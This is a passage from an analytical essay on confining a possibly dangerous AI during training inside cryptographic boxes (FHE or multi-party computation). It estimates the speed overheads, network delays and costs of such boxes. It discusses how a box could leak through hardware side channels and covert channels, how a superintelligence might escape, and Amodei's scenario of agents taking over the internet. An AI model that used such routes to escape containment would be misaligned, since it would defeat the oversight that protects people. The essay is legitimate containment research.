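| Rho and colleagues | Fine-tuning, one text | 61 seconds, one RTX 4090 | Encrypted training of all weights, with softmax | 6.9 times faster |
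| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 16 texts | 651 seconds, one H200 | Their own version of Rho's method | 8 times faster |
| Kun, fraud detector | Inference | 2 seconds, one CPU thread | Unencrypted, on a CPU | 4,000 times slower |
| Kun, recommender | Inference | 0.5 seconds, one GPU | Unencrypted, on a CPU | 50 times slower |
| Fan and colleagues | Inference, 128 tokens | 366 seconds, one H100 | Older encrypted method, same GPU | 4.5 times faster |

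Some baselines are not even measurements. *Cachemir* calculates its competitors' times from the number of operations they should need.

The same caution applies to chips designed for FHE. The US military research agency DARPA has funded several designs through its DPRIVE programme, and Kun's team plans to support hardware from Niobium, Cornami and Optalysys. If one of these chips ran encrypted programs 5,000 times faster than a single CPU thread, it would be only about eight times faster than the graphics processor. Kun's recommender took five minutes on one thread, and the graphics processor already ran it about 600 times faster. Kun expects graphics processors and Google's own AI chips to matter first, because data centres already have them.

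### An overhead of about a million

None of the papers on encrypted language models in the table gives an unencrypted time, but a rough estimate is possible. Zhang and colleagues' model has about 14 million weights in its two layers. Fine-tuning it with LoRA takes about four operations per weight per token, so 16 texts of 128 tokens need

4 × 14 million × 2,048 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations

An H200 can do almost 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak, so it could run the unencrypted step in little more than a tenth of a millisecond. The encrypted step would then be over 5 million times slower. No real program reaches the peak, and one this small spends most of its time on preparation. If the unencrypted step took 10 milliseconds, the encrypted one would be 65,000 times slower. Large training runs often reach about 40% of the peak, and at that rate the encrypted step would be roughly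 2 million times slower.

This estimate still leaves the original weights unencrypted. Training all of them took Rho and colleagues 5.5 times as long as LoRA with the same softmax. However, over half of that time went on the final weight update, and a larger batch would spread that time over more texts. Encrypted training today is roughly a million times slower than unencrypted training, but this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

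The overhead is lower for inference. An H100 needs at least 5 milliseconds to read Llama-3-8B's weights from memory and might take 20 milliseconds to process 128 tokens, so Fan and colleagues' encrypted inference is about 20,000 to 70,000 times slower. Encrypting the weights would nearly triple that slowdown if each matrix product became 4.6 times slower, as in Rho's test. The encrypted weights would take up about 7 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes.

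The 1,000- to 1,000,000-fold slowdown given in the 2024 forum post against cryptographic boxes is reasonably accurate. The lower end fits small networks with readable weights, and training is near the upper end or beyond it.

The post's other figure, 9 seconds to multiply two encrypted 32-bit integers, is a poor guide to how much encryption slows neural networks. An ordinary processor multiplies two unencrypted integers in about a nanosecond, so the slowdown would be 9-billion-fold, far outside the post's own range. Rho's product of two encrypted matrices took 1.26 seconds for 75 million multiplications, or about 17 nanoseconds each. Those multiplications were approximate, whereas the post's is exact, but neural networks tolerate small errors. The difference in speed comes mostly from packing thousands of numbers into each ciphertext, which doesn't help a program that multiplies one pair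 at a time.

### Does every extra step double the cost?

The post also gives a formula for the running time of FHE:

O(λ⁴ × 2ᴸ)

Here λ is the security level, typically about 128, and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must run one after another. According to the formula, each extra step doubles the computation required. A large training run has very many sequential steps, so if this were true, no chip could ever make encrypted training practical.

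An exponential like this does appear in the simplest kind of FHE without bootstrapping. In Gentry's whole-number scheme, multiplying ciphertexts also multiplies their noises, so noise of r bits grows to about 2r bits after one multiplication, 4r after two and r × 2ᴸ after L. The key has to be longer than the noise. Schemes like CKKS reduce the noise after each multiplication and need only a fixed number of extra bits per step, 59 in Fan's system.

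Bootstrapping removes even that growth. As Nandakumar and colleagues explain, a scheme with bootstrapping can handle any computation with fixed settings. The total time is then roughly

T ≈ G × c + B × b

where G is the number of ordinary operations, c is the time for each, B is the number of bootstrapping steps and b is the time for each of those. Making a network twice as deep roughly doubles G and B, so it roughly doubles the time.

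The post says its formula includes bootstrapping, in which case the exponent is wrong for overhead. The exponent might be a limit on program size, because a depth-L circuit of two-input gates can need up to 2ᴸ − 1 gates to produce one output. But an unencrypted computer would have to run those gates too, so they would cancel out of the overhead.

Fan and colleagues' measurements show that the time grows linearly with the number of layers. One middle layer of Llama took 11.1 seconds, so 32 such layers should take about 356 seconds, and the whole model took 366. The polynomials for its non-linear functions alone have a total depth of 1,290 multiplications. If each multiplication had doubled the time, the computation would have taken about 10³⁸⁸ times as long as a single step. *ReBoot* likewise finds that adding layers has only a moderate effect on the time.

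The formula therefore gives no reason to think that encrypted training must stay impractical. The argument against it depends on the measured overhead, which better algorithms and chips can reduce.

### Why an agent is harder still

The networks discussed so far do the same arithmetic whatever their data contain. An agent also needs an environment to act in. An encrypted model's commands are encrypted too, so an ordinary computer can't read them. Someone with the key could decrypt every command and encrypt every result, but then the model could affect the outside at every step, and the developer would have an ordinary sandbox with an extremely slow model in it. To keep the model confined, the agent's files have to stay encrypted, and its tools and the program that scores its work have to run under encryption too.

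Even generating text is slow under encryption. In the systems Kun knows of, the key holder decrypts each output and prepares the next input, so a long answer takes many exchanges. A sealed model would have to choose each token itself. *MOAI* reports that finding the most likely of 128,256 possible tokens under encryption takes 2.5 seconds. The model would then have to process an entire table to look up that token without revealing which one it was. If each token took 5 seconds, an episode of 10,000 tokens would take almost 14 hours, and reinforcement learning needs many episodes.

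Ordinary programs are much less suited to encryption than neural networks are. They branch, and an encrypted computer has to run every branch. They also repeat steps until some condition holds, but the computer can't read the result of that check, so it has to continue up to a fixed limit. If a command usually finishes in one second but the developer allows ten minutes for difficult cases, the encrypted version always runs for the equivalent of ten minutes. That makes it 600 times slower, before counting the slowdown from encryption itself. Similarly, if an episode is limited to 100 commands, an agent that finishes after five still takes as much computation as one that uses all 100.

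Compilers and operating systems also need exact integers and comparisons, so they can't use the approximate arithmetic that makes encrypted neural networks tolerably fast. Schemes that work on individual bits can run them, but slowly. *ReBoot* cites one such system that took 28 minutes to run a single training step of a three-neuron network. The post's figure of 9 seconds per multiplication is more relevant here. At that speed, a billion multiplications, which take one processor core about a second unencrypted, would take 285 years.

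Some environments would be much easier to encrypt. A simulation of a fixed number of objects over a fixed number of time steps can do the same arithmetic whatever happens in it, much like a neural network. The Newtonian physics simulator that davidad suggested for sealed training might therefore be feasible long before an encrypted Linux machine. Web search would be far harder, because a search engine can't answer a query it can't read. If the developer put a copy of the web inside the box instead, every search would have to process every page.

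## Splitting the AI among several computers: a cheaper cryptographic box

FHE is slow because one computer holds all the data and has to process it without being able to read it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead splits the data among several computers, so that none of them has enough to read it. In 2026 Lysandre Terrisse, who writes about cryptographic boxes on the forum LessWrong, proposed building Christiano's box this way. Terrisse argued that the box would run orders of magnitude faster than with FHE, and that its secrecy would not depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

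The cryptography dates from 1988, when two groups independently published protocols that let three or more parties compute any function of their secrets. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published one, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård published the other. Terrisse uses a simplified version of the second protocol, which assumes that every computer follows its instructions.

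*FHE can't save us* also discusses adding MPC on top of FHE, so that no single company or government would control a superintelligence, but concludes that this would make a cryptographic box about 100 times more expensive. Terrisse wants to use MPC in place of FHE.

### A secret on a line

Suppose a developer wants to hide the number 4. She picks a random slope, say 1, and draws the line 4 + x. She gives Alice's computer the line's value at x = 1, which is 5. Bob's computer gets the value at x = 2, which is 6, and Charlie's gets the value at x = 3, which is 7. These values are called shares. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. For example, Alice and Bob could calculate 2 × 5 − 6 = 4.

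One share reveals nothing about the secret. The computers use arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 1,008 (division works because 1,009 is prime), and the developer picks the slope at random, with every value equally likely. For each of the 1,009 possible secrets, exactly one slope would have given Alice a 5, so her share leaves every secret as likely as it was before, however much computing power she has.

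Now suppose the developer also hides the number 2, using the line 2 + 4x.

| | Value at zero | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Second secret | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Sum | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Product | 8 | 30 | 60 | 98 |

To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two shares. The results lie on a new line whose value at zero is 6, and the computers don't have to exchange any messages. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) notes that any weighted sum can be computed this way, as long as the weights are public. This would save much of the work in a neural network with public parameters, but a box has to hide the parameters too.

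### Multiplying takes a round of messages

If each computer multiplies its two shares, the results are points on a curve whose value at zero is 8, the right answer. The curve is a parabola because it is the product of two lines, and three computers give just enough points to find its value at zero. Multiplying by another line would make a cubic, which takes four points. The computers therefore have to turn the parabola back into a line before they go on.

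1. Each computer picks a random number in advance and shares it out twice, once on a parabola and once on a line. Say Alice picks 20, Bob 5 and Charlie 12. When the computers add up the shares they receive, they have points on a parabola (42, 53 and 70) and on a line (39, 41 and 43). Both have the value 37 at zero, but no computer knows this.
2. Each computer adds its point on the random parabola to its product and sends the result to the others. The three results are 72, 113 and 168, from which everyone can calculate the value at zero: 3 × 72 − 3 × 113 + 168 = 45. This is the answer plus 37, and since nobody knows the 37, it reveals nothing about the answer.
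3. Each computer subtracts its point on the random line from 45, which leaves 6, 4 and 2. These lie on a line whose value at zero is 8.

Only the second step has to wait for the multiplication. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share one round of messages, so the number of rounds depends on how many multiplications have to happen one after another. Adding computers reduces the number of rounds further, but the number of computers needed grows quickly. Five computers could do two multiplications in a row before they had to exchange messages, but ten in a row would take 1,025.

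When the secrets are single bits, addition gives XOR and multiplication gives AND, as in FHE, so the three computers can run any program. Christiano's argument that the box confines the AI applies here too, because Alice's shares contain no information about the AI that her computer could leak.

Two computers are not enough, because without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, they can compute XOR privately but not AND.

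### The Game of Life, three times slower

Terrisse tried the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. With the right starting pattern, it can run any program. An AI could in principle be written as such a pattern, and the three computers would only need to know the rules and upper limits on the size of the grid and the number of steps. Each step of a large pattern called Breeder 1 took about a second, about three times as long as in the unprotected version.

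That is well below Babcock and colleagues' limit of about ten. But Alice, Bob and Charlie were lists in a single Python program on one machine, and sending a message meant copying a number from one list to another, so the test did not include any network overhead.

Multiplication was still slow. Terrisse also ran two simpler programs on a row of 256 cells. One uses only XOR, which needs no messages, and ran at about 133,000 steps a second. The other also uses AND and ran at about 4,000. The overhead would also be far more than 3 when measured against a well-written Game of Life program, which updates 64 cells with a few instructions.

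Neural networks slow down more under MPC, even before counting communication delays. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network shared between two parties took at least 72 milliseconds to run, excluding those delays. If the same model takes about a millisecond unprotected, MPC makes it take about 70 times as long.

### Ten billion rounds

The computers should not be too close together, because one might pick up another's shares by accident. Researchers have confirmed covert channels between computers at distances of up to 87.5 metres, and suspect that others reach hundreds of metres. Terrisse recommends separating the computers by at least a kilometre, but this adds a delay to every round of messages, because no message can travel faster than light.

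Suppose a training run has a million steps and the model has 100 layers. If each layer needs 50 rounds on the way forward and 50 on the way back, each step takes 10,000 rounds and the whole run takes 10¹⁰. With the computers 1 km apart, the delay is

10¹⁰ × 1 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 33,000 seconds

or about 9 hours. If two of the computers are on opposite sides of the Earth, 12,756 km apart in a straight line, it is about 13.5 years. A real cable would have to go round the planet, through glass that slows light by about a third, so the true figure would be more than 30 years.

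Network equipment also adds delay, which researchers usually set to a standard value when they test MPC. *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares MPC with FHE, uses round trips of 0.02 milliseconds for a local network and 70 milliseconds for distant sites. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) uses 0.2 and 40 milliseconds. Each round of the protocol needs only a one-way trip, because all the computers send at the same time.

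| Connection | One-way delay | Delay over 10¹⁰ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km at the speed of light | 3.3 microseconds | 9 hours |
| Local network, *Beyond Latency* | 10 microseconds | 28 hours |
| Local network, *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* | 100 microseconds | 12 days |
| Distant sites, *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* | 20 milliseconds | 6.3 years |
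| Distant sites, *Beyond Latency* | 35 milliseconds | 11 years |
| 12,756 km at the speed of light | 43 milliseconds | 13.5 years |

A three-month training run could tolerate an added delay of 9 hours, and perhaps 12 days. The computers could therefore be in separate buildings a few kilometres apart, but not on different continents. This is awkward because governments that don't trust each other would be good candidates to hold the shares, and each would probably want a computer on its own soil.

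*Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026) shows the same effect on a small scale. Its system runs part of a fraud-detection model under MPC and the rest normally. When the researchers raised the round-trip time from 1 millisecond to 40, the share of running time spent on MPC rose from about 58% to 95%. If the rest of the work took as long as before, the MPC part took 11 to 15 times as long. Reducing the bandwidth made no difference, because even the largest model sent only 19 megabytes.

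Cutting rounds to save time can be risky. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* reports that an earlier protocol, which multiplied a series of numbers in a single round, leaked private information. The paper replaces it with one that needs more rounds.

Ordinary software would slow down much more than a neural network, because it mostly runs one instruction at a time. A processor core runs about a billion instructions a second. If each one depended on the last and needed ten rounds, that second of work would also take 10¹⁰ rounds, or 9 hours at a distance of 1 km. MPC therefore makes a sealed neural network much more practical but does little for an agent that needs a sealed Linux machine to work in. Garbled circuits, an older technique, need only a few rounds however long the program is, but they send more data and rely on a mathematical problem being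 hard to solve.

### Gigabytes for every paragraph

Language models also send far more data than the fraud detector. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports one of the fastest systems, which splits BERT-large, a model with about 340 million parameters, between two graphics processors. Processing 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, takes 3.0 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of messages. It also uses up 37 gigabytes of keys, which the system must prepare in advance for each paragraph. An earlier system, Sigma, took 4.0 seconds, 2.8 gigabytes of messages and 49 gigabytes of keys.

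Unprotected, BERT-large should take 5 to 10 milliseconds on one of these processors, so protection would make it about 300 to 600 times slower. Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* (2026) gives a lower figure: a mid-sized language model goes from under a second to more than 60 seconds. It also describes a small component that chooses which of several models should answer a question. This component adds about 4 seconds, roughly the time needed to run the smallest of those models, with 4.4 million parameters, under protection. Unprotected, a model that small needs a few milliseconds, so protection would slow it by a factor of around 1,000.

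Terrisse therefore seems to be right that MPC is orders of magnitude faster than FHE, which slowed Fan and colleagues' inference by a factor of about 20,000 to 70,000. The comparison is rough because their model was much larger. The fastest MPC systems also differ somewhat from Terrisse's proposal. Systems like FuseFSS need only two computers because their keys depend on a hardness assumption, though a milder one than FHE's. If a third computer prepares the keys, it must also stay separate from the other two.

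MPC has improved quickly. According to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a 2022 system sent 281 gigabytes to run the smaller BERT-Base once, and a 2023 system sent 0.99 gigabytes. An FHE system sent only 0.16 gigabytes, because under FHE one computer does all the work and only the encrypted input and output have to be sent.

Training would multiply these amounts. *LRD-MPC* (2026) credits SecureML as one of the first systems to train deep networks under MPC, but the recent measurements for language models are nearly all of inference. At FuseFSS's rate of about 19 megabytes per token, processing a trillion tokens, a modest training set for a language model today, would require 1.9 × 10¹⁹ bytes of messages. Sending them would take almost 12 years on a link carrying 50 gigabytes a second, the fastest in *Beyond Latency*. The keys would add about 290 exabytes (290 billion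 gigabytes). These figures cover only the forward half of training, on a model that is tiny by current standards.

Developers could cut the 12 years to under three months by buying fifty such links, but no amount of money would shorten the delay between continents.

### Keeping the shares apart

Christiano's box fails if someone solves the mathematical problem behind FHE. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox) describes a claimed discovery that would have affected FHE schemes based on one such problem, learning with errors, but the schemes turned out not to be broken. The cryptographer Matthew Green (quoted in Willison 2026) argues that this is the best possible time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old ones. He makes an exception for AI undermining all the hard problems at once, which is what someone boxing a superintelligence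 has to worry about.

Terrisse's box would survive it, but any two of its three computers together hold everything needed to read the AI. The key to Christiano's box can stay in a safe while the AI runs, whereas Terrisse's computers have to exchange messages billions of times without ever revealing their shares to each other.

If each of the three computers had an independent 1% chance of leaking its shares, the chance that at least two leaked would be about 0.03%. But the failures might not be independent, because all three computers would probably run the same software, perhaps on the same model of chip. In 2026, one supplier's mistake put several developers' tests online. More computers would help. With seven, the developer could use more complicated curves, so that any three computers could pool their shares and still learn nothing.

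The messages need protection too, because an eavesdropper who collects enough of them can reconstruct the shares. With an ordinary encrypted connection, security would again depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The alternatives are a guarded wire between each pair of buildings, which Terrisse suggests, or a one-time pad, a random key as long as the messages.

The one-time pad is perfectly secret in theory, but a machine that used it still leaked. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted messages with a Bell Telephone machine called the 131-B2. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in another part of the lab spiked whenever the machine combined a message with its key, and that the original message could be read from the spikes. Terrisse's box could leak in the same way when the developer splits the AI into shares and when she puts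 the answer back together, so the computers used for those steps need as much protection as the other three. Terrisse also suggests metal cages that block radio waves, signal jammers and underground sites, but warns that signals have escaped from such cages before.

Terrisse's earlier plan, from 2023, relied on a form of homomorphic encryption for quantum computers, published by Min Liang, that was supposed to provide perfect secrecy with a slowdown of at most three times. Five months later, Terrisse reported in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that the scheme leaked information. One basic operation flips a second bit only if the first bit is 1, and the encrypted data changed only when that flip happened, so anyone watching could tell what the first bit was. Terrisse found a fix for some operations, but not enough to run every program,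 and eventually gave up on the scheme. Liang did not reply to emails about the flaw.

The 1988 protocols have had far more scrutiny than that scheme, so a similar flaw in their mathematics is unlikely, and the hardware is the bigger worry. While still working on the quantum version, Terrisse guessed that a box would have about a 95% chance of failing against a superintelligence that wanted to get out, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the mathematics.

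Terrisse also worried that a fast cryptographic box would help people who want to train a dangerous AI in secret, because they could rent computers from cloud companies without the companies being able to see what they were running. Terrisse thought such people would more likely be caught earlier, while they were still developing the software, but was unsure whether the research did more good than harm and offered to stop if most people thought it didn't.

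## A frontier training run under encryption: how small the overhead would have to be

An encrypted training run needs h times as much computing as an ordinary one, where h is the overhead. Currently, h is around a million for training under FHE and in the hundreds or more for running a language model under MPC. How far h would have to fall depends on whether a developer would accept a smaller model, a later one or a larger bill in exchange for encryption. Simple arithmetic on published estimates gives a rough threshold for each.

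### A smaller model

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With the same chips and the same amount of time, an encrypted run could do only

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ h

useful operations. At h = 25 that is 2 × 10²⁵, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At h = 1,000 it is 5 × 10²³, which is near the size of GPT-3 if, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests, each GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before. At h = 1,000,000 it is 5 × 10²⁰. By the same rule, that is less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

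A developer could also use more chips. According to Epoch AI, training Grok 4 took 246 million processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s, though this figure relies on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it did nothing else, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about a week. An encrypted version would take 68 days at h = 10, almost 19 years at h = 1,000 and about 19,000 years at h = 1,000,000.

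Very long runs are also a bad idea because chips and algorithms improve in the meantime. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If a dollar buys g times as much effective computing each year, the run achieves an amount proportional to

L × g⁻ᴸ

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. *Trends in AI* has chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year. Together these make g about 4.5, so the best run lasts about eight months. Epoch AI, using a simple model of the same kind, gets about nine.

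Colossus 2 could finish an encrypted run of Grok 4's size in nine months only if the overhead h were below 40. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. Even if all of them worked on this run, h could be at most about 430, so no developer could buy enough chips to finish it in time if h were a million.

A run of GPT-4's size is a more modest target. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 2,000 runs in nine months, so the site could complete one encrypted run in that time if h were at most 2,000. MPC might meet that threshold if training has about the same overhead as running a model, but nobody has shown this for a large language model. The developer would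 also have to divide the chips among at least three separate sites, because MPC protects nothing if one building holds all the shares.

### A later model

Another way to measure the cost of encryption is to ask how far behind it would put a developer. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that loses a factor of h is therefore left with the computing that the leading developers used t years ago, where 5ᵗ = h, or

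t = ln h ÷ ln 5

The delay is 1.4 years for h = 10, 4.3 years for h = 1,000 and 8.6 years for h = 1,000,000.

The developer could, however, use newer algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress, by how much less computing is needed for a given level of ability or by how much more ability a given amount of computing produces. On the first measure, if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective computing grows 15-fold a year, and the delay falls to ln h ÷ ln 15.

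| h | Size of the encrypted run (operations) | Delay from computing alone | Delay with current algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 25 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10²³ | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 years | 5.1 years |

The last column is probably too optimistic for large overheads, because a small run benefits less from new algorithms. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for runs of about 10¹⁶ operations the gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. At that rate, the delay for h = 1,000,000 would be 7.2 years. A run of 5 × 10²⁰ operations is much larger than that, so the true delay should be between 5.1 and 7.2 years, as long as the new algorithms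 work under encryption. Some may not. For example, many recent models save computation by using only part of the network for each token, but an encrypted computer would have to run all of it.

The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth a year gives a delay of 3.9 to 5.0 years for h = 1,000, before accounting for better algorithms. If training compute grew only as fast as the capacity of newly sold AI chips, about 2.5 times a year, the delay would be 7.5 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that developers could use roughly 3,000 times as much computing for their largest models in 2030 as they do now, if fivefold growth continues until then. That would be enough to train a model of today's size under encryption at h = 3,000, but by then it would be far behind the best unencrypted models.

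Even opponents of encrypted training allow that several breakthroughs might eventually reduce FHE's overhead to a factor of between 10 and 100. They add that ordinary AI chips will keep improving in the meantime, but because h is a ratio, this matters only if encrypted computing improves more slowly. It might, since current encrypted systems can't use the low-precision numbers that give AI chips much of their speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the world's chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do.

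### The delays developers have accepted

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under the formula based on computing alone, a delay of one to two years corresponds to h between 5 and 25. Babcock and colleagues guessed that responsible developers might tolerate an h of up to about ten, which is within this range and would put them almost a year and a half behind.

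Developers have volunteered for much shorter delays. OpenAI's two-week training pause corresponds to h = 1.06. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a frontier model to improve future ones, which gives the same h. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, or h = 1.2. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, or h between 1.3 and 1.5.

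These comparisons overstate how much the waiting period slows a developer, who can continue other work during it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even if all progress stopped for those 14 days, the world would gain only 84 days over six generations of models. His argument is about how fast AI should develop, and he wants Anthropic to stop altogether, but his calculation also shows how far current practice is from an overhead of ten.

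If every developer had to encrypt its training, the delay would give the whole industry the extra time that Amodei wants, but an agreed slowdown could provide the same time without using up any chips. It would also leave researchers free to study the models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. They could not study encrypted models. The case for encryption therefore has to rest on the escapes it would prevent.

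### A larger bill

Suppose a developer insists on a full-sized model, has enough chips, and simply pays for h times as much computing. Let K be the cost of the unencrypted run, p the chance of a serious escape during it, r the share of that chance that encryption removes, and D the harm an escape would do. Encryption is worth its cost if

p × r × D > (h − 1) × K

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. If a similar run costs K = $500 million without encryption and has a 1% chance of a serious escape, and encryption halves that chance, then at h = 10 encryption adds $4.5 billion to the cost and removes half a percentage point of risk. The harm from an escape would have to exceed $900 billion for encryption to be worth the money.

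| h | Added cost | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 million | $100 billion |
| 10 | $4.5 billion | $900 billion |
| 1,000 | $500 billion | $100 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | $500 trillion | $100,000 trillion |

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, encryption would be worth paying for only if h were below 4. At h = 1,000,000, encryption would not be worth its cost even if an escape killed all 8 billion people on Earth and each life were valued at $10 million, a total of $80,000 trillion.

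These results depend heavily on p and r, and nobody knows either. If the chance of a serious escape were 10%, the harm needed at h = 10 would fall to $90 billion, and Amodei's scenario would easily justify the cost. If an ordinary sandbox would stop nearly every escape, p would be much lower and the cost would not be justified.

The cost of frontier training runs is also growing, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. If it keeps growing at that rate from the release of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, a leading run at the end of 2026 would cost almost $3 billion, and encrypting it at h = 10 would add about $25 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The harm needed to justify the expense of encryption would rise to about $5 trillion.

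### Who would pay

This calculation counts the harm to everyone. The developer would pay the whole cost of encryption, but most of the damage from an escape would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear a tenth of the damage, the threshold at which encryption was worthwhile for it would rise from $900 billion to $9 trillion. No company could pay a tenth of that, so the threat of being sued is a weak reason to encrypt.

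Competition makes this worse. Opponents of cryptographic boxes argue that labs build AI to deploy it, and that no lab could spend ten times its computing budget on containment while its rivals spent nothing. The evidence on how labs use their chips supports them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 because scaling up its newer training methods would have taken more time and OpenAI was under strong market pressure. Epoch AI's Josh You, cited in Transformer, estimated that OpenAI would have needed about half its graphics processors for three months to do a single run of 10²⁷ operations, and thought this "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed those chips to serve its customers and run experiments. An encrypted run of only GPT-4's size would need the same amount of computing at h = 50.

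Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can also start a race to the top, because job candidates and sometimes customers reward responsible practices and rivals then copy them. This may work for inexpensive practices, such as letting in outside evaluators, but it seems unlikely to work for one that costs billions of dollars and puts a company more than a year behind its rivals. Amodei wants a law to require the longer waiting period, and Häggström criticises him for not adopting it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

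If a law required every frontier developer to encrypt its training runs, no developer would be at a disadvantage for doing so. But each would have a much stronger reason to cheat than it would under a law requiring a 60-day waiting period. A developer that ignored the waiting period would gain 60 days, while one that secretly trained without encryption would get h times as much useful work from its chips.

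### Who would hold the keys

If the overhead fell far enough for someone to train a superintelligence under FHE, whoever held the secret key and chose the safety test would decide whether the rest of the world ever got access to it. Opponents of cryptographic boxes think this concentration of power could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI.

The usual reply is to split the key using threshold cryptography, in which n people or institutions each hold a part and any m of them can decrypt a message together. With nine holders and a threshold of six, a group of five learns nothing, and any four can block a release by refusing to take part. A higher threshold makes it harder for a group to seize the AI, but lets a smaller minority block a release that everyone else considers safe.

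Sharing the key adds much less overhead than running the whole AI under MPC, because the holders need to cooperate only when they decrypt something. But the owner of the data centre, who can't read the encrypted model, can still delete it, and six holders who agree can still do whatever they like. The holders would also have to agree on the safety test before training began, which may be harder than agreeing to decrypt a model that has already passed.

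The objection also applies to ordinary training. A company that trains a superintelligence without encryption has a readable copy on its own computers, and its executives can use it without asking anyone. A shared key spreads power more widely than that. The worry is strongest for a box with a single key holder, particularly if the box hides from governments what the holder is training.

### Encrypting only part of the work

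If encrypting a full run is too expensive, a developer could encrypt just a part of it. When a fraction f of the computing is encrypted, the overhead for the whole run is

1 + f × (h − 1)

If encryption made each training step 1,000 times as expensive (h = 1,000), encrypting the last 1% of a run would make the whole run about 11 times as expensive, and encrypting 0.1% would double its cost.

If a developer encrypted only part of training, the last part would be the natural choice because the model is most capable then. The developer would still have a readable copy of the model from just before encryption began, which could be almost as dangerous. The last part of training is also now often reinforcement learning, which requires tools and an environment that are much harder to encrypt than the network itself.

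Encrypting the early part of the run instead would suit the "infant AGI" that Byrnes expects. But encryption is least needed early in a language model's training, when the model is only learning to predict text.

A developer could also encrypt a small experimental run. At h = 1,000, a run of 10²² operations would use 10²⁵, or 2% of the computing used to train Grok 4. This would be a sensible test of the cryptography, but a model that small is unlikely to need such strong confinement. Encryption would be easier to justify for a small run with an untested training method, if its developers thought the method might produce a model far more capable than expected for its size.

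The most affordable version would encrypt only the final run of each new model. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion. A run costing $500 million would be less than 6% of that, so encrypting it at h = 10 would raise the total by half. But all the experiments would remain unencrypted, including internal research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

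### An overhead of 1

Even if encryption added no overhead, so that h were 1, it would protect people only from what the AI does before anyone decrypts its results. Faster encryption would not supply the verifier that *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* relies on. That verifier is a filter, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that filtering for AI alignment is computationally intractable. It should still be possible to verify answers that are easy to check, but a whole AI is not easy to check.

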